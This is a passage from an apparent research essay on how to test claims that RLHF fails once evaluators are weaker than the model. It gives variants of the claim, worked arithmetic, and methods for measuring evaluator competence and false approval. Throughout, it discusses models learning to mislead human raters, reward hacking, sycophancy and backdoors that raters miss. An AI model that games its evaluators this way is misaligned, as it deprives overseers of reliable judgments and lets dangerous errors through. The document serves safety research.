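Casper and colleagues list another fundamental problem under the heading "Humans can be misled, so their evaluations can be gamed." In the widening version, this becomes a quantitative prediction that preference training increases false approval more when evaluators are less competent.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) published a similar hypothesis in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished three rewards, which correspond to true quality, rated quality and proxy reward. They predicted that in their experiment approval would rise out of proportion to correctness, and that evaluators would make more errors, including more false approvals. Neither prediction involves evaluator competence, and they list the lack of evaluators with varying abilities as a limitation. The widening version adds evaluator competence to their prediction about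 false approval.

This version uses false approval rather than the gap between approval and correctness because the gap can grow for a harmless reason. The gap equals the wrong outputs that evaluators approve minus the correct outputs that they reject, as a share of all outputs. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and evaluators reject 12 of those and approve 12 of the wrong ones. The gap is zero. After training, the model explains its answers more clearly, so evaluators reject only two right answers but still approve 12 wrong ones. The gap is now 10 points, although no error has become harder to notice. False approvals also do more damage as a training signal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains that false approvals teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold reward from good answers.

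Researchers can isolate the effect of preference training by training a second copy of the model on true quality, as Wen and colleagues did. If false approval rises from 30% to 45% with preference training and from 30% to 34% in the copy, D is 15 − 4 = 11 points.

They also need to specify the range of competence. Aschenbrenner's guessing rater is 50% competent and teaches the model nothing about backdoors, so D may be largest at middling competence and disappear at the lowest levels. A careful defender would claim widening only between, say, 55% and 90%. False approval must also have room to rise. If the weakest evaluators already approve 90% of wrong outputs, F can rise by at most 10 points, and the prediction might fail for that reason alone.

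Suppose researchers train three models with evaluators whose competence is 90%, 75% and 60%. D values of 2, 6 and 12 points respectively would support the widening version, while 6 points at every level would refute it. Even with a constant D of 6 points, though, preference training would have made errors harder for all three groups of evaluators to notice. Someone who expects good behaviour to carry over to hard tasks should therefore predict more than that D won't widen, for example that it will stay under 3 points at every level.

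### The threshold version

Aschenbrenner's phrase "break down" and Greenblatt's remark about "qualitatively very superhuman" models both suggest that preference training works up to a point and then fails. In the threshold version of the claim, the gap stays small until evaluator competence falls below a stated level, then grows abruptly.

This rules out nothing until a defender names the level, c\*. The defender must also say how small "small" is (g), how big the jump will be (j) and how far competence must fall for the whole jump to happen (w). A complete prediction would be, for example, that the gap stays within 5 points until competence falls to 65% and is at least 20 points by the time competence falls to 60%.

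A gap of 15 points at 80% competence or 5 points at 60% would refute this prediction. So would a steady climb from 5 points at 80% to 20 points at 60%, because the gap would exceed 5 points well before competence fell to 65%. Researchers need several groups of evaluators close to the threshold, because with only one group at 90% and another at 55%, they could not distinguish a jump from a steady climb.

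People could reject the threshold version because they expect a small gap at every level of competence, or because they expect a gap that grows steadily. An optimist who rejects it has to say which they expect and, if they expect a small gap, must name a competence below c\* at which the gap will still be small.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for sudden failures of this kind in four simulated environments, including road traffic and a video game. They trained models on nine flawed proxy rewards and varied the models' size, among other things. True reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was the average speed of the traffic, small models let a car merge onto a motorway, but larger ones stopped it at the entrance, which raised the average speed and left the car's passengers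 stuck.

This shows that abrupt failure is possible but not universal. However, Pan and colleagues varied the model's ability rather than an evaluator's competence, and their rewards were formulas. Their results support the threshold version only if we assume that weakening the evaluator has the same effect as strengthening the model.

### The reversal version

The reversal version uses the most severe meaning "fails" could have. It claims that when the evaluator's competence is below a stated level, preference training makes the model worse than it was before training, if it continues long enough.

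In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking in almost this way, which is narrower than usual. For them, it occurs when training on a proxy leaves a model with lower true reward than it started with. They chose this threshold because a developer whose model falls below it would have done better to leave the model alone. They also require the proxy to correlate with true reward on the starting model's behaviour. Otherwise, training on the exact opposite of what developers want would count as reward hacking. The reversal version needs a similar condition. It should cover only evaluators with a competence above 50%, because those who usually prefer the worse answer will obviously make a model worse.

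It may seem odd that evaluators who are right more often than not could do this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact condition for any unwanted kind of output to become more common. Applied to wrong answers to a single prompt, their result is:

change in the share of wrong answers = p(1 − p)(m_wrong − m_right) / Z

Here p is the share of wrong answers in the starting model, and m_wrong is the average of exp(r/β) over those wrong answers, where r is an answer's reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. m_right is the same average over right answers, and Z is the average over all answers. (The β used by Shapira and colleagues is 1/β here.) Wrong answers become more common exactly when m_wrong is larger than m_right. Because the exponential grows fast, a few wrong answers with very high rewards can outweigh many with low rewards.

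Suppose half of the starting model's answers are wrong. Right answers have a reward of 1. Nine in ten wrong answers have a reward of 0, but the rest are very persuasive and have a reward of 3. By the Bradley-Terry formula, evaluators with these preferences pick a right answer over a wrong one 67% of the time. Training raises the share of right answers from 50% to 55% with β at 2, but lowers it to 48% with β at 1 and to 15% with β at 0.5.

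The same evaluators can therefore improve a model or damage it, depending on how hard the developers train. A defender who specifies the evaluators' competence but not the amount of training could choose whichever result suits the claim. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) also gives a two-point example in which RLHF lowers true quality even though the reward looked predictive during training. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) traces such damage to the tails of the error, meaning how often the measure greatly overrates something.

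Because of the factor p(1 − p), moderate training can hardly make wrong answers to a prompt more common if the starting model almost never writes them. The formula also treats each prompt separately and assumes that training finds the ideal solution. It leaves out the optimists' main hope, that good habits learned on easy prompts will restrain a model on hard ones.

To test the reversal version, researchers would fix c′ and k′, train to at least k′ with evaluators below c′, and compare Q with Q₀. If Q goes from 50% to 53%, the prediction fails. If Q drops to 44% while a copy trained on true quality improves, the prediction succeeds. Without the copy, the drop might only show that the training procedure was faulty.

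Optimists who deny the reversal version should claim only that true quality will not fall in the models that ordinary training reaches. They can't rule out a fall across all possible policies. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower true reward. They prove that, when every possible policy is allowed, a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

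Laidlaw and colleagues offer some mathematical support for this. With both gains in standard deviations, and ρ for the correlation between proxy and true reward in the starting model, they proved that:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

χ² also measures how far the model has moved, and it grows faster than KL distance when the model writes things the starting model hardly ever would. With ρ at 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.33. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is negative, so true reward may fall. In the paper's test with a language model, a large reward model stood in for true quality. The starting model scored 16.4, the model trained without any penalty scored 9.2, and the model trained with a well-chosen KL penalty scored 16.8. Both sides could cite this result as support unless they agree on a penalty beforehand.

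### The no-repair version

The no-repair version is that collecting more judgments from evaluators of the same competence does not close the gap. If it did, the gap would be an expense for developers rather than a limit. This is a precise form of one thing Casper and colleagues may mean when they call people's poor judgment of hard tasks a fundamental problem.

The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how much evaluators' mistakes overlap, as well as on how accurate each evaluator is. Suppose each evaluator judges 70% of answers correctly. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 11 evaluators will be right about 92% of the time. If they are all wrong about the same 30% of answers, the vote will be right 70% of the time, however many evaluators vote. Researchers who test this version therefore need to report both the evaluators' error rates and how much their mistakes overlap.

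*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound". If an evaluator wants one of M equally likely things, and the feedback carries at most C bits of information about which one, then in the simplest case a model must guess wrong at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂M of the time. With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits, that is half the time. The result depends on holding C fixed. Independent judgments of the same answer would each add some information, so C would grow and the minimum error rate would fall. The theorem therefore supports the no-repair version only where new judgments mostly repeat the information in the old ones.

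Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers feedback with a consistent bias on a hard subset of tasks. If something reliably flags those tasks, a limited number of extra queries about them can bring the gap down to any chosen size. But the flag is new information that the same evaluators might not be able to supply, so success with flags would not refute the no-repair version, which is about more judgments of the same kind.

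The same goes for AI assistance. Elasky and colleagues gave weak model judges an independent critic of each answer. In three of five model pairings, this cut false approvals by 7 to 10 points compared with judges who heard only from the answer's author. Even if a critic closed the gap completely, the no-repair version could still be true, but it would then be a reason to use critics rather than to abandon preference training.

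A gap of 12 points with 1,000 judgments, 11 with 10,000 and 11 with 100,000 would support the no-repair version. A fall from 12 to 6 to 1 would refute it if the defender had set t at 3 points. Optimists also need to set a number, since anyone who promises only that more data will help can always ask for more. If there is no gap at the start, the experiment tests neither position.

### How the versions relate

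The ceiling version can be false while the widening version is true. For example, three groups of evaluators might each answer 45% of the questions correctly but judge with a competence of 60%, 75% and 90%. If training took their models from 40% to 50%, 55% and 62%, all three would beat the ceiling. But if D were 12, 6 and 2 points, the widening version would still hold. The reverse is also possible, if every model stalls below 45% and its errors remain as easy to notice as before.

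The reversal version predicts more damage than the widening version. In the example above, false approval rises most with the weakest evaluators, yet even their model improves by 10 points. Reversal can occur without widening, because a model can get worse in ways that evaluators notice. But if true quality falls while approvals hold steady, the gap must grow.

A single training run could refute the ceiling version and support the reversal version if true quality first rose above the evaluators' own score and then fell below where it started.

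The threshold version can be true even if results are good everywhere above the threshold. It can also be true if the gap widens, provided the widening above the threshold is slight. The no-repair version can be true alongside any of the others wherever there is a gap.

### Three kinds of failure

People use "failure" for three outcomes, each predicted by a different version of the claim. The ceiling version predicts that true quality stops improving, the widening version predicts that errors become harder to notice, and the reversal version predicts that true quality falls. The threshold and no-repair versions are about the gap. Hidden errors can widen it, but it can also grow without them, as it did with the clearer explanations.

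Training can make a model's errors harder to notice without increasing the number that go unnoticed. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and evaluators approve 30% of the wrong ones, or 12 answers. After training, the model gets 80 right and evaluators approve half of the wrong ones, or 10 answers. The false approval rate has risen by 20 percentage points, but evaluators approve fewer wrong answers. If the model had improved only to 70 and evaluators had approved 60% of the wrong answers, they would have approved 18.

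The argument that preference training could end in catastrophe depends on errors that people fail to notice. In this scenario, people come to rely on AI for important work, approve something seriously wrong, and find out too late to fix it. A model that stops improving once it matches its evaluators is disappointing but not dangerous. If quality fell visibly, developers could go back to the starting model. Wen and colleagues worry that future systems could mislead us, "causing us to lose control unknowingly". They think it less harmful for a model to exploit only the reward model, because people who recognise bad outputs can reject them.

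Even a large rise in false approval would not establish the catastrophic conclusion. A wrong date and a security backdoor count equally in the share of correct outputs, so a rise of 12 points does not show that any of the approved errors was dangerous. The catastrophic argument also does not strictly require training to make errors harder to notice, because backdoors that the starting model already writes would get past raters who cannot see them.

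## Measuring true quality, evaluator competence and task difficulty

To test any version of the breakdown claim, researchers must know which outputs are correct on the tasks where evaluators cannot tell. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same obstacle for scalable oversight, the search for supervision methods that still work once models become more capable than people.

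Researchers can measure true quality even when evaluators can't judge it, if they have a source of truth that they keep from the evaluators. This might be an automatic check, a group of better experts, a flaw the researchers planted, or the outcome of acting on the output. They can also use a small model as a deliberately weak evaluator.

### Automatic checks

The easiest way to measure true quality is with a software check, like those that developers use to reward answers in maths and coding. Researchers hide the result from the evaluators, who see only the model's output. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which people judged model-written programs without running them or writing tests, and the researchers used test results as the measure of true quality.

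Software can grade thousands of outputs, which is enough to detect small changes in the gap. But relying on software restricts the experiment to tasks with checkable answers. The results apply to the tasks people worry about only if evaluators make similar mistakes on both kinds of task.

The checks are also sometimes wrong. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) had GPT-5.1 answer questions by querying databases. On one set of questions, the usual rule, which requires exactly the same result as a reference query, marked 54.2% of the answers correct. The rule rejected some right answers because of their form, such as 0.83 instead of 83%, and some of the reference queries were wrong.

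The check's mistakes can be counted as evaluators' mistakes. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and evaluators approve 12 of the 40 wrong ones, a false approval rate of 30%. If the check wrongly fails six right answers that the evaluators approved, the researchers will count 18 approvals among 46 "wrong" answers, or 39%. They should therefore have somebody read a sample of the answers on which the check and the evaluators disagree.

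A check on final answers also misses bad reasoning. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, tested this by putting 60 conceptual errors, such as misstated rules or formulas, into sound solutions without changing any digits. Its automatic checks flagged none of them.

### Stronger experts

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. They then look for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. For medical advice, the weaker group could be people with no medical training and the stronger group doctors. In the comments, Cotra endorsed the condition that the experts and their data stay out of the training entirely.

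Cotra intended her setup to improve supervision, but it can also test whether preference training fails beyond evaluator competence. Researchers would train the model on laypeople's preferences, and doctors would grade its answers from before and after that training.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) first tried something like this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. One came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other, QuALITY, has questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. Working alone, participants got 57.2% of the exam questions and 48.6% of the story questions right. When they could question an unreliable AI assistant, they got 75.4% and 76.8%, higher than the assistant's own scores. Published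 estimates for experts were 90% and 93.5%.

The experiment shows that suitable tasks exist, but it does not test preference training. Bowman and colleagues did not train the model further, used existing answer keys instead of experts, and told participants the right answer after each question. Each task had five participants, and the team dropped the best one from each because those two had scored 84% and 89% without help. This was reasonable, since someone who beats the model cannot be part of the weaker group. But it means the remaining participants' low competence was partly the researchers' choice, so their scores are weak evidence of how hard people in general find these questions.

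Experts can be wrong too. Two doctors may disagree about medical advice, so at least two should grade each answer separately, and researchers should report how often they agree. If the doctors agree only 85% of the time, a difference of two or three points between groups of evaluators may come from the doctors' grading.

### Where checks and experts run out

Leike thinks that checking outcomes and sandwiching both have a limited future, because "they're not going to scale". Sandwiching will eventually stop working because there will be nobody to hire who knows more about the task than the people already judging it. One of his examples for checking outcomes is whether a long series of actions by an AI agent would harm somebody, which no one wants to find out by letting the agent carry them out.

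This limits how far the results extend, but it does not prevent tests today, since researchers can deliberately use weak evaluators.

Cotra considered what would come after sandwiching, when a model is better than everyone at a task like picking stocks. Her starting assumption was that methods that had worked in several subjects, and for people at several levels of ability, would have a good chance of working for models slightly better than the best people. No expert could confirm that extrapolation, but it gives researchers a reason to use four or five grades of evaluator, since a trend across them is a better basis for extrapolation than a single comparison between novices and experts.

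### Planted flaws

Leike prefers a method that does not require experts to judge the original output. Researchers deliberately add a flaw to a copy of an output whose quality they do not know. The altered copy is very likely worse than the original, so they know which of the two an evaluator should choose.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used this method to test how well AI models judge research. They rewrote experiments from published machine learning papers as proposals, then made a copy of each with one flaw, such as giving one of the competing methods more tuning. The typical edit changed only 2% of a proposal of about 1,050 words. Claude Opus 5 chose the sounder proposal in 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs.

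That figure counts a pair only if the model chose correctly with the proposals in both orders, so it is not the c of the five versions, and guessing would score 25%. When each order is counted separately, the best models scored between 86% and 88%, and guessing would score 50%. The two measures differ most for judges whose choice depends on the order. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% when each order was counted separately, but only 43% when both had to be correct.

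Graduate-level reviewers audited a sample and estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid. If the labels on the other 14% were random, a perfect judge would score about 93%. Researchers need this ceiling to measure how far an evaluator falls short.

Planted flaws show how many errors evaluators catch, but not how often they reject good work. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), a study of AI agents that search games for bugs, the researchers could not calculate a false alarm rate because parts of the game without a planted bug might still contain an accidental one. *EngTrace* avoids this problem by planting errors only in solutions already verified as clean. Each model judge saw the altered step and the original separately, and a catch counted only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original. The four judges labelled at most about a third of the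 conceptual errors as errors.

A greater problem is that planted flaws may not resemble the flaws models produce. Leike warns that when planting a flaw, it is "quite difficult to make it natural". His team at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code in which people had planted bugs, and it became much better at finding planted bugs. People judging real model-written programs were more accurate on average when they had the model's criticisms, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. Leike suggests training models to plant flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. This would make the test stricter, but the flaws would still not be the ones that preference training selects for. Planted flaws are therefore a good way to measure evaluators' competence, but they reveal little about how training changed a model's own errors.

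### Outcomes seen later

Someone who cannot tell whether advice is good can sometimes find out by following it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with 200 people who used a shopping chatbot. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. They decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

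The researchers had written the product details themselves, so they could also calculate how well each person did. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account.

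| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots seemed equally good from the first ratings alone. The same people gave the later ratings after learning one more fact, so no expert was needed to show that the first ratings were mistaken.

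In this study, though, the outcome was a line in a table of product details, and participants saw it immediately. During training, another language model simulated both the customers and the outcomes. Real outcomes can take years and depend on luck. For example, a patient may recover despite bad advice. Outcomes also exist only for advice that someone followed. Participants who bought nothing got no further information, although the chatbot may have talked some of them out of a good purchase.

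### A weak model in place of people

OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments used a small model to supervise a larger one on questions with known answers. With this method, researchers can create evaluators at, for example, ten levels of competence by training ten models of different sizes, which gives them finer control over competence than hiring people would. They can also repeat a run as often as their budget permits.

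The approach's weakness is that small models may not make the mistakes people make. Leike calls the comparison "reasoning by analogy", but another of OpenAI's experiments gives it some support. The team trained a model to write solutions to school maths problems so that a small model could reliably judge whether the solutions were right. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at judging them, though Leike had not expected this to work at all.

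In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty people choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choice, but on some trials the page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. When Wu told fifteen language models that they had chosen the other answer, nine of them accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time. Those nine could reread their earlier reasoning. Without it, the rate for one of them, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most of the models also readily gave up a choice when the experimenter pressed them to reconsider. A small model can therefore be as accurate as a crowd worker and still reward different errors.

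For this reason, results with model evaluators are best used to find the general shape of an effect, such as whether the gap grows steadily or jumps. A claim about people needs at least one run with people of comparable competence.

### Scoring an evaluator

Once researchers have the truth, they can compare it with the evaluators' verdicts. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 80 are right.

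| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator approves | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Evaluator rejects | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The evaluator gave the correct verdict on 84 answers, but somebody who approved everything without reading it would score 80%. When most answers are right, an evaluator can get high plain accuracy just by approving them.

Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving right and wrong answers equal weight:

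balanced accuracy = (share of right answers approved + share of wrong answers rejected) / 2

Here it is (95% + 40%) / 2, or 67.5%. Approving everything would score 50%, as would guessing.

Balanced accuracy also equals c, the share of mixed pairs in which an evaluator picks the correct output, if the evaluator judges each answer separately and guesses at random when the verdicts match. For one right and one wrong answer drawn at random from the table, the evaluator approves only the right one 38% of the time (0.95 × 0.40) and only the wrong one 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.60). Both get the same verdict in the other 59% of pairs, and guessing gets half of those right. The evaluator therefore picks the right answer in 67.5% of pairs (38 + 29.5). Real evaluators may do better on pairs, because seeing two answers together can reveal where they differ, so a study should measure competence on single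 answers or pairs, whichever its training uses.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and truth, with approval and correctness each counted as 1 and their opposites as 0:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers approved, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers approved and FN the number of right answers rejected. For the table, the formula gives (76 × 8 − 12 × 4) / √(88 × 80 × 20 × 12), or about 0.43. A perfect evaluator scores 1, guessing scores 0 on average, and an evaluator who is always wrong scores −1.

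The coefficient usefully accounts for how much a verdict can be trusted, but it also changes with the share of right answers, which is a drawback for these experiments. Suppose training raises that share from 80% to 95%, while the evaluator still approves 95% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones. Balanced accuracy stays at 67.5%, but the coefficient falls from 0.43 to 0.30, because most rejected answers are now right. Balanced accuracy is therefore safer for comparing evaluators before and after training, since a researcher using the coefficient could report a loss of competence when the evaluator had not changed.

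Neither number is enough alone. An evaluator who approves 40% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones also has a balanced accuracy of 67.5%, but has a false approval rate of 5% instead of 60%. Studies should publish the whole table. They also need plenty of wrong answers, since a 40% rejection rate measured on only 20 of them has a standard error of 11 points, compared with about 2.5 points on 400.

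### Before and after training

The predictions of the widening, threshold and reversal versions are based on evaluator competence measured before training. Researchers also need to measure it again on the trained model's outputs, to see whether those outputs have become harder to judge.

Evaluator competence can change a lot even when nobody rewards persuasion. In the school maths experiment that Leike describes, the team also trained a model only to get the answers right, and people became less accurate at judging its solutions. A fall in competence after preference training therefore doesn't show that the evaluators' preferences caused it. The comparison must include a copy of the model trained on true quality, as the widening version already requires.

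The share of errors that evaluators catch can also fall without any error becoming subtler. Suppose the starting model makes 20 obvious errors, of which evaluators catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 30%. They catch 24 of the 40, or 60%. If training removes all the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, they will catch 6 of 20, or 30%. The false approval rate rises from 40% to 70%, though evaluators approve 14 errors instead of 16. Researchers can check for this by comparing catch rates on only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

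It is better to use new evaluators for the second measurement, or to mix outputs from both models without labels, because people who have already judged hundreds of answers may have learned the model's habits or become tired of them.

### Checking and solving

The ceiling version compares the model with E, the share of tasks that evaluators can do themselves, while the other versions use how well evaluators judge, which is a different ability. Participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues scored 57.2% on exam questions. That score measures how well they solve problems, and is little evidence of whether they could spot a bad argument for a wrong answer.

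Checking work isn't always easier than doing it, although people usually assume it is, and Leike builds his hopes for automated safety research on that assumption. Ebadian and colleagues point out that an AI agent may be able to carry out an experiment and report the results without noticing that the experiment cannot support its conclusion. Checking someone else's long proof can also be harder than writing one's own, because the reader has to find the one bad step among steps that look right.

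Researchers can measure how well evaluators solve tasks and how well they judge outputs by splitting the tasks at random and having each evaluator solve one half and judge outputs on the other. The split keeps evaluators from judging answers to problems they have just solved, which they would do unusually well. The two scores are not directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% when picking the better of two outputs, 25% on a question with four options and almost nothing on an open question.

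### Missing information and missing ability

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish two reasons an evaluator might misjudge an output. The evaluator may not see everything the model did, or may see all of it but be unable to interpret it. Their example of the second is a person who has a complete proof but lacks the skill to tell whether it is correct.

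In their model, an output has various features, such as being correct or being secure, and the evaluator cares about each to some degree. True quality is the sum of each feature's actual strength times its weight. Rated quality uses the same weights but the strengths that the evaluator believes in. Subtracting one from the other gives:

rated quality − true quality = sum over features of (believed strength − actual strength) × weight

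If security has a weight of 5, and an evaluator believes that an insecure program is fully secure, the rating will be 5 points too high. The formula is the same whatever caused the false belief, so researchers cannot tell from a measured gap whether the evaluator lacked information or ability.

The reason matters because Casper and colleagues consider a lack of ability a fundamental problem and a lack of information, as with the robotic hand, a tractable one. In an appendix, they add that even information that developers could supply may be hard to present clearly.

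Researchers can test whether evaluators lack information or ability by supplying the information and measuring again. If competence rises from 60% to 90% when evaluators get the full file and an afternoon to read it, they mostly lacked information, but if it rises only to 63%, they mostly lacked ability. By this test, evaluators lacked information under the five-minute limit on the story questions, since other people who read without that limit got 93.5% right.

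It is not always clear whether an evaluator lacks information or the ability to use it. Casper and colleagues concede that an evaluator who has all the information but too little time or attention may be no better off than one who has only part of it. For example, a person given a million lines of code has all the information but will never read it. Specialist knowledge is also hard to classify, because five years of chemistry can't be handed to an evaluator the way a single missing fact can.

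Many experiments create weak evaluators by withholding something from them, because this is easy. A commenter on Cotra's post recommended doing this by giving people who could do the task too little time or hiding some of the facts. Such an experiment can still show how a model responds to evaluators who make mistakes. But if its gap closes when the evaluators get more time, the result is evidence about the problem that Casper and colleagues consider tractable. To provide evidence of the problem they consider fundamental, a study needs evaluators who still fail with all the time and documents they ask for.

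### Random and systematic error

A majority vote removes independent mistakes but not shared ones, so a test of the no-repair version has to report how much evaluators' mistakes overlap. If 101 people independently judge an answer, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this principle in 1785 in a study of juries.

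A mixture of independent and shared mistakes is more realistic. Suppose each evaluator has a 67.5% chance of being right on 80% of tasks, and a tempting mistake lowers that chance to 30% on the other 20%. Average accuracy is still 60%, but a majority vote of 101 evaluators will be right on almost all the ordinary tasks and wrong on almost all the tasks with a tempting mistake, which makes it right about 80% of the time overall. Voting lowers accuracy on the tasks with a tempting mistake, since a single evaluator would be right on 30% of them.

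This pattern is easy to overlook. If two evaluators are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 16% of tasks. In the mixture, both will be wrong on about 18%, a difference too slight to detect in a small study. Researchers can find the pattern by having 20 or more people judge the same outputs and plotting the share who judged each output correctly. Independent mistakes produce one cluster around 60%, while a shared mistake produces a second cluster well below 50%.

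Bowman and colleagues report both individual scores and the results of votes that gave more weight to confident participants. Voting raised accuracy from 57.2% to 66.0% on the exam questions, but only from 48.6% to 50.0% on the timed story questions. One explanation is that different people know different facts about law or biology, but nobody had time to read the story. With four voters and 100 questions per task, the difference is only suggestive.

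Shared mistakes have several causes. Casper and colleagues mention misconceptions many people share, and instructions that push everyone in the same direction, such as rules about acceptable text that lead people to prefer evasive answers. Ebadian and colleagues found that model judges tended to favour flawed designs that looked more specific or conventional. Repeated answers from one model can also agree but be wrong. In an example from Venkat and Anjali, staff stopped filling in a database's location column years ago. A model that relies on that column to count the sites in one state that hold a chemical will answer 2, when the true figure is 213. Asking again will not help, because the model has no way to see that the column is out of date.

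The effect of evaluators' mistakes also depends on which pairs they get wrong. Wu trained reward models on preference data after reversing 30% of the choices. Reversing choices in pairs with a clear winner left most of the signal intact, but reversing them in the closest pairs removed nearly all of it. The reward model's preference then flipped on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the reversals were in the clear ones. Tired or hurried evaluators are likely to make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so evaluators with an average competence of 70% can still produce seriously flawed training data.

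### Scales of difficulty

An experiment on what happens as tasks get harder needs a scale of difficulty. One option is the time a specialist takes to do the task. This measure is easy to understand, has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful, and doesn't depend on which model or evaluator is in the study. But how long a task takes doesn't determine how hard the result is to judge. Copying out 2,000 addresses takes days, yet anyone can check a sample of them, while an expert may need only ten minutes to write a short proof that no one without that expertise can check. The time an expert needs to check an output would be more relevant, but it depends on how clearly the model writes, which training can change.

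The difference between expert and novice scores is closer to what the breakdown claim is about. In Bowman and colleagues' figures, this difference is about 33 points for the exam questions and 45 for the timed story questions. Both figures compare how well people solve the questions, and the expert score on the exam questions is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would score. A better measure would compare how well experts and novices judge the same outputs. The difference can also be small when a task is extremely hard for everyone. For example, if novices score 52% on pairs and experts 55%, the difference is only three points. Researchers should therefore report the experts' score along with the difference.

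Item response theory, which designers of school and university exams use, puts people and tasks on a single scale. Each evaluator has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, b. For choices between two outputs, where guessing gives 50%, a simple version is:

P(correct choice) = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(b − θ))

An evaluator whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty b chooses correctly 75% of the time. This falls to 63% if the task is one unit harder and 56% if it is two units harder. Researchers estimate θ and b by fitting them to the choices of many evaluators on many tasks. The difference b − θ then measures how far a task is beyond an evaluator's competence.

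It also relies on strong assumptions. A single ability for each person makes little sense if the tasks include both chemistry and contract law, so each subject may need its own scale. The formula also never goes below 50%, so it can't represent outputs that most people get wrong. Those are the systematic errors that matter most to the breakdown claim. Researchers should list them separately instead of treating them as very difficult.

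The best scale depends on the purpose. A scale based on evaluators' judgments is the most direct way to test how the gap depends on competence, and expert time is a useful independent check. If the gap grows along one scale but not the other, the conclusion depends on the definition of "harder", and the study should report this.

### Difficulty that assumes the conclusion

Whatever scale researchers choose, they must place the tasks on it without using the result they want to explain. Suppose a team trains a model, labels the tasks on which it misled evaluators as hard, and then reports that preference training misleads people on hard tasks. This is the circular argument about chemistry questions with numbers added, and the team would reach the same conclusion even if training had no effect.

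If a model gives wrong answers on 1,000 tasks both before and after training, and evaluators approve 30% of wrong answers at random each time, they will approve about 300 after training. If the team then labels those tasks hard, the false approval rate on them is 100% after training by definition, but it was only 30% before, so chance alone produces a rise of 70 points.

Choosing the tasks on which the starting model misled evaluators causes the opposite error. The rate would then fall from 100% to 30%, and training would seem to have made the model more honest. Researchers can avoid both errors by setting the difficulty before training, using one group of evaluators and one batch of the starting model's outputs. They then measure the gap with different evaluators and new outputs.

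A milder form of the problem affects benchmarks that keep only difficult items. Ebadian and colleagues removed the pairs that a panel of models had judged correctly in both orders, which is sensible for a benchmark meant to show differences between strong models. But the 77.9% for Claude Opus 5 is therefore its accuracy on the remaining, harder pairs, and it would probably have done better on the full set. The filter may also have raised the share of mislabeled pairs, since good judges tend to be marked wrong on them. Anyone using such a benchmark to measure competence should also score the evaluators on the unfiltered pairs.

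## Measuring the gap between rated and true quality

Evaluators approve some outputs because they are correct and others because they miss what is wrong. Once researchers know which outputs are correct, they can count the two separately. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct (the Q of the five versions), t the share of correct outputs that evaluators approve, and f the false approval rate. Then:

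approval = p × t + (1 − p) × f

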